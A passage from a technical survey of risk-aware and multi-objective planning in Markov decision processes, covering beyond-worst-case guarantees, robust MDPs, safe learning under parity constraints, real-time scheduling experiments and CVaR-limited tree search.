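This gives (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and so on. Never switching gives (1, 2), which is also on the frontier, but it isn't optimal for any weighted sum that gives the first reward positive weight. If the first reward has weight 1 and the second has weight $c$, switching after $r$ steps is better than never switching when $2(3/2)^r > c$, which is true for every large enough $r$. For example, with $c = 1{,}000$, switching after 16 steps is better. If the first reward has weight 0, never switching is optimal,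 but so is another strategy that gets only (0, 2).

Missing this corner makes little difference, because switching late comes arbitrarily close to it. The planner can lose much more when the trade-off curve is a staircase. Suppose the commuter minimises the average journey time plus $c$ times the longest journey time.

- If $c$ is above 1.34, the bicycle is best.
- If $c$ is between about 0.25 and 1.34, it is best to try the train once and then cycle.
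- If $c$ is below about 0.25, the car is best.

The strategy that allows three attempts is the best one for a limit of 60 minutes, but no weighted sum of the average and slowest times selects it. Its average is 37.45 minutes and its slowest run takes 58. On a straight line between the points for a single attempt and the car, a slowest time of 58 minutes corresponds to an average of 36.3, so for any weight, one of those two strategies has a better weighted sum. Mixing them would not achieve that average within 58 minutes, however, because the mixture's slowest run would take 71 minutes.

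Grand-Clément analyses another formula, which scores a strategy by the smallest of its several returns. At least one strategy that maximises the smallest return is on the frontier, but others may not be. For example, (3, 3) has the same smallest return as (3, 5) but is not on the frontier. Maximising the smallest return also misses frontier points such as (2, 9). To recover them, the planner can subtract a target from each return before taking the smallest, but must then choose the targets, much as with thresholds.

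Thresholds work better than weights for combining a sure guarantee with an expectation. They can select every corner of the staircase, and a designer is more likely to know an acceptable limit than how much average reward to trade for a better worst case. Weights make sense for expected quantities with known prices, such as revenue and server rental. Chatterjee and colleagues' linear program can use thresholds and weights together.

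If the thresholds are too strict, the planner learns only that no strategy meets them and has to relax them. The solver may also return a strategy with an unnecessarily weak guarantee when the thresholds are too loose. The planner can correct this with a second calculation that tightens the guarantee as far as possible without lowering the expectation.

For several expected payoffs, this amounts to lexicographic optimisation, which maximises the most important payoff first and uses the others only to break ties. Main and Randour prove that this doesn't require randomisation if all expectations are finite. But in their example with the target, the lexicographic optimum is $(1, \infty)$, and only a randomised controller reaches it.

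## Planning when the model is wrong, learned or large

The algorithms so far assume that every transition, probability and reward is known, and that the model is small enough to analyse in full. In practice, engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data, and they may overlook some events altogether. Realistic models can also have far more states than a computer can list. There are methods for handling each of these problems, but they preserve some types of guarantee better than others.

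### Which errors break which guarantee

A sure guarantee depends on which transitions are possible and on their weights, but not on their probabilities. The constructed example from the section on long-run averages illustrates this with a safe action that yields 1 and a risky one that yields 5 with probability 0.8 and −3 otherwise.

Suppose the planner's model either has the wrong success probability for the risky action, which is really 0.6, or omits a loss of 50 that the action causes once in 100,000 steps. For the sure guarantee, the controller takes ten risky steps, then 31 safe ones if the total reward from the risky steps is not positive. For the other guarantees, it always takes the risky action.

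| Guarantee | Correct model | Success probability is really 0.6 | Model omits the rare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff above 0 on every run | holds | holds | broken |
| Mean payoff above 2 with probability one | holds (3.4) | broken (1.8) | holds (3.3995) |
| Ten steps earn more than 0 with probability at least 99% | holds (99.91%) | broken (94.5%) | holds (99.90%) |
| Worst 5% of ten-step totals average at least 10 | holds (11.6) | broken (−8.3) | holds (11.5) |

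The sure guarantee would also hold if losses came in streaks, whereas the last two rows assume that the steps are independent.

The breach in the last column matters little in practice, because it requires a run on which the large loss keeps recurring far more often than once in 100,000 steps, and such runs have total probability zero. With a deadline, however, a single occurrence of an overlooked event may be enough to make the controller late. The controller in the example could also protect itself by taking safe steps until the sum is positive, instead of always taking 31, but this works only if the safe action really is safe.

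A model can also contain transitions that never happen in reality. These may make the planner reject good strategies, but they cannot invalidate a sure guarantee. An almost-sure guarantee can fail, because a controller that keeps trying until it succeeds relies on success being possible. As long as success is possible, its exact probability doesn't matter for a logical requirement such as "succeed eventually".

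An engineer who is unsure whether a transition exists can therefore include it with probability zero and use the witness-and-secure strategy described earlier.

Sometimes the engineer has several candidate models and doesn't know which is right. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) considers controllers that must succeed in all of them. Even if the controller only has to avoid certain states with probability one, the problem is PSPACE-hard. The controller can rule out a candidate after a transition that the candidate does not allow. The worst-case running time of the paper's algorithm doubles with each additional candidate. Benyamine and colleagues note that maximising the average payoff over the candidates is NP-hard if the true model never changes, although dynamic programming works if a new model applies at every step.

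### When an opponent picks the probabilities

Robust MDPs are the standard way to plan with uncertain probabilities, and Grand-Clément describes them as an active field since the mid-2000s. The planner specifies a set of possible probabilities and maximises the expected payoff under the worst ones in the set. In the BWC problem, by contrast, the opponent picks the outcomes directly.

Suppose the planner in the example knows only that the success probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. Always taking the risky action has an expected payoff of at least 1.8, so a robust planner chooses it over the safe action, even though it could lose every time. If the range is 0.3 to 0.8, the worst expected payoff is −0.6, and the robust planner chooses the safe action.

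| Controller | Mean at 0.8 | Mean at 0.6 | Mean at 0.3 | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 3.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −3 |
| Ten risky steps, with repairs | 3.39 | 1.68 | 0.47 | 1/41 |

The controller that makes repairs keeps its minimum whatever the risky action's true probability of success, but if that probability is below one half, the controller would do better to choose a safe action.

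Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, prove that a robust MDP is equivalent to a turn-based game between the controller and an opponent, in which chance also plays a part. They assume that the opponent chooses a distribution separately for each state and action, from a set with finitely many corners, so any choice is equivalent to picking a corner at random. If the set contains every possible distribution, each corner is a single outcome, and the robust MDP becomes the worst-case game of the BWC problem.

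The translation preserves the whole distribution of payoffs, so it also works for CVaR and entropic risk. Solving these robust MDPs for expected discounted or long-run average rewards is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a problem in both NP and coNP. The quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games from October 2026 should therefore also apply to these robust MDPs. If the controller cannot observe the state, the long-run average problem is undecidable.

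A common objection to worst-case planning is that the environment is rarely hostile. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst conditions may be too conservative.

Abate and colleagues also point out that many policies can have the same worst case. For example, suppose one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and both actions are worthless, so they tie under the worst-case criterion, although the second is better for every other value of $\xi$. Abate and colleagues therefore look for a policy that has the best worst case and is not dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well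 for all possible probabilities and better for some. They prove that such a policy always exists and compute it with little extra computation.

Unlike a tie-breaking rule, BWC planning does not require the best possible worst case. It can therefore select the strategy in the last row of the table, whose worst case is lower than that of playing safe.

This reply works only if an acceptable minimum exists. If every useful flight could meet a gust that would bring the drone down, the BWC problem has no solution, and a robust model that limits the probability of such gusts is more useful.

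### Learning without breaking the rule

A controller can also improve a poor model while it runs, but this is difficult because its guarantee must hold while it learns.

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, assume that the controller knows the states, which transitions are possible, and a lower bound on their probabilities, but has to learn the probabilities and the rewards. The controller must satisfy a parity condition, either surely or with probability one, and should get a high mean payoff.

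The list of possible transitions is essential because a tiny error in it can change a mean payoff completely. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and, in the model, the controller can stay there forever. If the controller actually has a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving to a state that gives 0 forever, the mean payoff is 0 with probability one. Mistaking that chance for two in a million would not change the mean payoff.

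If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the planner can first delete the unsafe actions and then use any learning method on the rest. This is not enough for parity conditions. In one of Křetínský and colleagues' examples, the condition requires the controller to use action $a$ infinitely often, but action $b$ may give a higher reward. The controller tries each action many times to estimate the unknown probabilities. If $b$ seems better, it plays $b$ for $K$ steps, then $a$ once, and repeats this forever. The condition then holds with probability one, and the mean payoff is probably close to optimal.

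If the condition must hold surely, the controller plays the better action in longer and longer phases, with a permanent fallback as in the earlier inspection example.

The table shows what a controller can achieve in a single end component, for any chosen error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\gamma$. "Best" means best among strategies that satisfy the condition and are chosen with knowledge of the model.

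| Parity condition | End component | Memory | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | good | unbounded | the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |
| Sure | any | unbounded | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |
| Almost sure | good | unbounded | the best, with probability one |
| Almost sure | any | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ |

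Křetínský and colleagues prove that these results are the strongest possible. For components that are not good, they use an example with two good regions and a state between them that a run may visit only finitely often. The controller must eventually stop comparing the regions and commit to one, and however long it waits, it may choose the worse one because of misleading data.

If an MDP has several end components, the same results hold for whichever one the run settles in. The paper leaves open how to choose a component before knowing its rewards.

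The amount of data required may be enormous. With $n$ states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a smallest positive probability of $\pi_{\min}$, an optimal memoryless strategy for the learned model is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum if every learned probability is accurate to within

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\pi_{\min}}{24n}$$

and every learned reward to within $\varepsilon/4$. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and an error of 0.1, the probabilities must be accurate to about 1 in 24,000. The controller explores by choosing actions at random, and the bound on how long this takes is exponential in the number of states. For example, if it must make 20 correct two-way choices in a row and any mistake sends it back to the start, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. The paper has no experiments.

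### Scheduling hard and soft tasks

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) tests the simpler case, in which the planner can delete unsafe actions in advance. A processor runs jobs from several tasks. Jobs from hard tasks must always meet their deadlines, and each missed deadline of a soft task has a cost. The scheduler should minimise the average cost per time step.

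In the first example, a hard task and a soft task each submit a job every three steps, and each job must finish within two steps. The hard job takes one step. The soft job takes one step with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.6, and missing its deadline costs 10. The best safe schedule finishes the soft job whenever it takes only one step, for an average cost of 2 per step. Ignoring the soft task would also be safe, but would raise the average cost to 3.33 per step.

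The scheduler starts with the deadlines, the costs, and the possible running times and gaps between jobs. It learns how likely each time and gap is. Since safety does not depend on these probabilities, it can compute all safe schedules before any job arrives.

Learning can still conflict with safety, because the scheduler discovers a soft job's running time only by finishing the job. Suppose a hard task needs the processor for two steps out of every four, immediately on arrival. Every three steps, a soft task submits a job that takes one or two steps and has a deadline of two steps. The scheduler can learn from the soft jobs that arrive when the processor is certain to be free for long enough, such as those at steps 6, 18 and 30, but only one such job arrives every 12 steps.

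Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give two conditions that a program can check. Safe learning is possible if each soft task sometimes submits a job that the scheduler can certainly finish in time. Learning takes polynomial time if the scheduler can also quickly reach a situation from which it can safely finish all further jobs of any chosen soft task. For example, 5,300 observations are enough to learn the probabilities of five possible running times to within 0.05 each, with 95% confidence.

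The number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and the exact solver Storm timed out on all but the smaller systems. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore used tree search limited to safe actions, as in the POMDP planners described earlier. They compared it with two versions of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the value of each action from experience. One version had a shield that blocked unsafe actions, while the other had only a very large penalty for missing a hard deadline.

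| System | States | Optimal cost | Tree search, safe actions only | Deep Q-learning with shield | Deep Q-learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hard task, 2 soft | $10^4$ | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1 hard, 3 soft | $10^5$ | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.47 | missed a hard deadline |
| 2 hard, 5 soft | $10^{10}$ | unknown | 1.93 | 2.39 | missed a hard deadline |
| 4 hard, 12 soft | $10^{30}$ | unknown | 1.2 | 2.68 | missed a hard deadline |

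The penalty did not prevent missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems that had hard tasks. Safe tree search did better than shielded deep Q-learning on the large systems, but not on every small one. In the largest system, the search did almost as well when guided by a simpler rule that always runs the hard job with the earliest deadline first, and runs soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. The cost rose from 1.2 to 1.3, and the rule doesn't require computing the safe schedules in advance.

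The costs are averages over only 600 steps, so small differences mean little. The search explored 500 nodes at each step, which took 1 to 4 minutes on a laptop. That is far too slow for a real processor, though better code would make it faster.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues say they stopped learning before reaching the accuracy their theorem requires, so the guarantee on near-optimal cost does not hold in these tests, though the guarantee on hard deadlines still does. With 10,000 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the required accuracy would be about one in eight million, and their bound on the data would exceed $10^{14}$ observations. In practice, the estimates became good much sooner. In a small system, the optimal cost computed from the learned model quickly approached the true value of about 0.06.

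### Tree search for tail risk

Other researchers use tree search to control tail risk in large models. Ordinary tree search stores only the average result of each action, so it cannot distinguish a guaranteed reward of 5 from an even chance of 10 or 0.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) maximises the expected reward while limiting the CVaR of the total cost. Its first algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, estimates the CVaR of each action from simulations and penalises risk with a weight that rises while the estimate is above the remaining budget and falls while it is below. The search therefore gradually selects actions that are too risky less often. A second version, W-MCTS, adds to the estimate a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a state more often.

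The theorem for CVaR-MCTS guarantees that, with high probability, the true CVaR is at most slightly above the limit once the estimate is within the limit and the search has visited every internal node often enough. This takes about 148,000 visits per node for the worst 10% of outcomes, one type of cost, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The bound for W-MCTS does not require a minimum number of visits, but it depends on a constant that describes the model's initial error. If that constant is 1, the probability it guarantees is at most 73%.

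Zhang and colleagues first tested both methods on a small grid with hazardous cells and a horizon of 25 steps. Both methods brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, which ordinary tree search never did. The team then used four driving simulations with a horizon of 20 steps and 30 runs per method. The table shows the results for the highway simulation.

| Method | Mean reward | CVaR of cost, worst 10% |
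|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 0.414 | 0.695 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 |

The two methods had the highest rewards and the lowest tail costs in all four simulations, but it is unclear whether they met the limit. The stated limit is 0.2 times the horizon, or 4. If the CVaR figures are total costs, all seven methods, including ordinary tree search, are far below it. If the figures are costs per step, the limit is 0.2 and none of the methods meets it.

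In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) maximise nested CVaR, the step-by-step measure described earlier, instead of limiting the CVaR of the total cost. Their two algorithms, CATSO and PATSO, store a distribution of results for each action. CATSO records how often results fall near each point of a fixed grid, and PATSO stores the results themselves, capping their number if memory is short.

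The error in the estimated value at the root provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. The grid or the limit on stored results adds an error that further simulations do not remove. In tests, the two algorithms improved the worst outcomes and reduced catastrophic ones when the policy with the best mean was not the safest. Neither algorithm enforces a separate minimum, so a planner cannot use them to combine a guarantee with a high expected return.

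### Software for the original problems

There seems to be no implementation from 2025 or 2026 of the BWC or BAS algorithms for mean payoffs. The closest tests of the general idea are the older scheduling experiments and POMDP planners described earlier, which cover deadlines and discounted rewards.

The closest recent tool is SMPMC, from *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). It combines Storm with Z3, a solver for logical constraints, to find policies that satisfy constraints or work for a range of uncertain parameters. Its 372 benchmarks include finding fixed-memory controllers for POMDPs. It does not solve BWC or BAS problems.

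Some existing algorithms would also be impractical to run. Doyen and Guha point out that the older method for sure-almost-sure parity games takes exponential time on every input, not just the hardest ones, because it tries all the opponent's memoryless strategies.

For mean payoffs, computing time is probably not the main obstacle, given the game solvers described earlier. A test on a realistic model would show how long the risk and repair phases must be, and whether an engineer would accept the losses a controller may accumulate before a repair.
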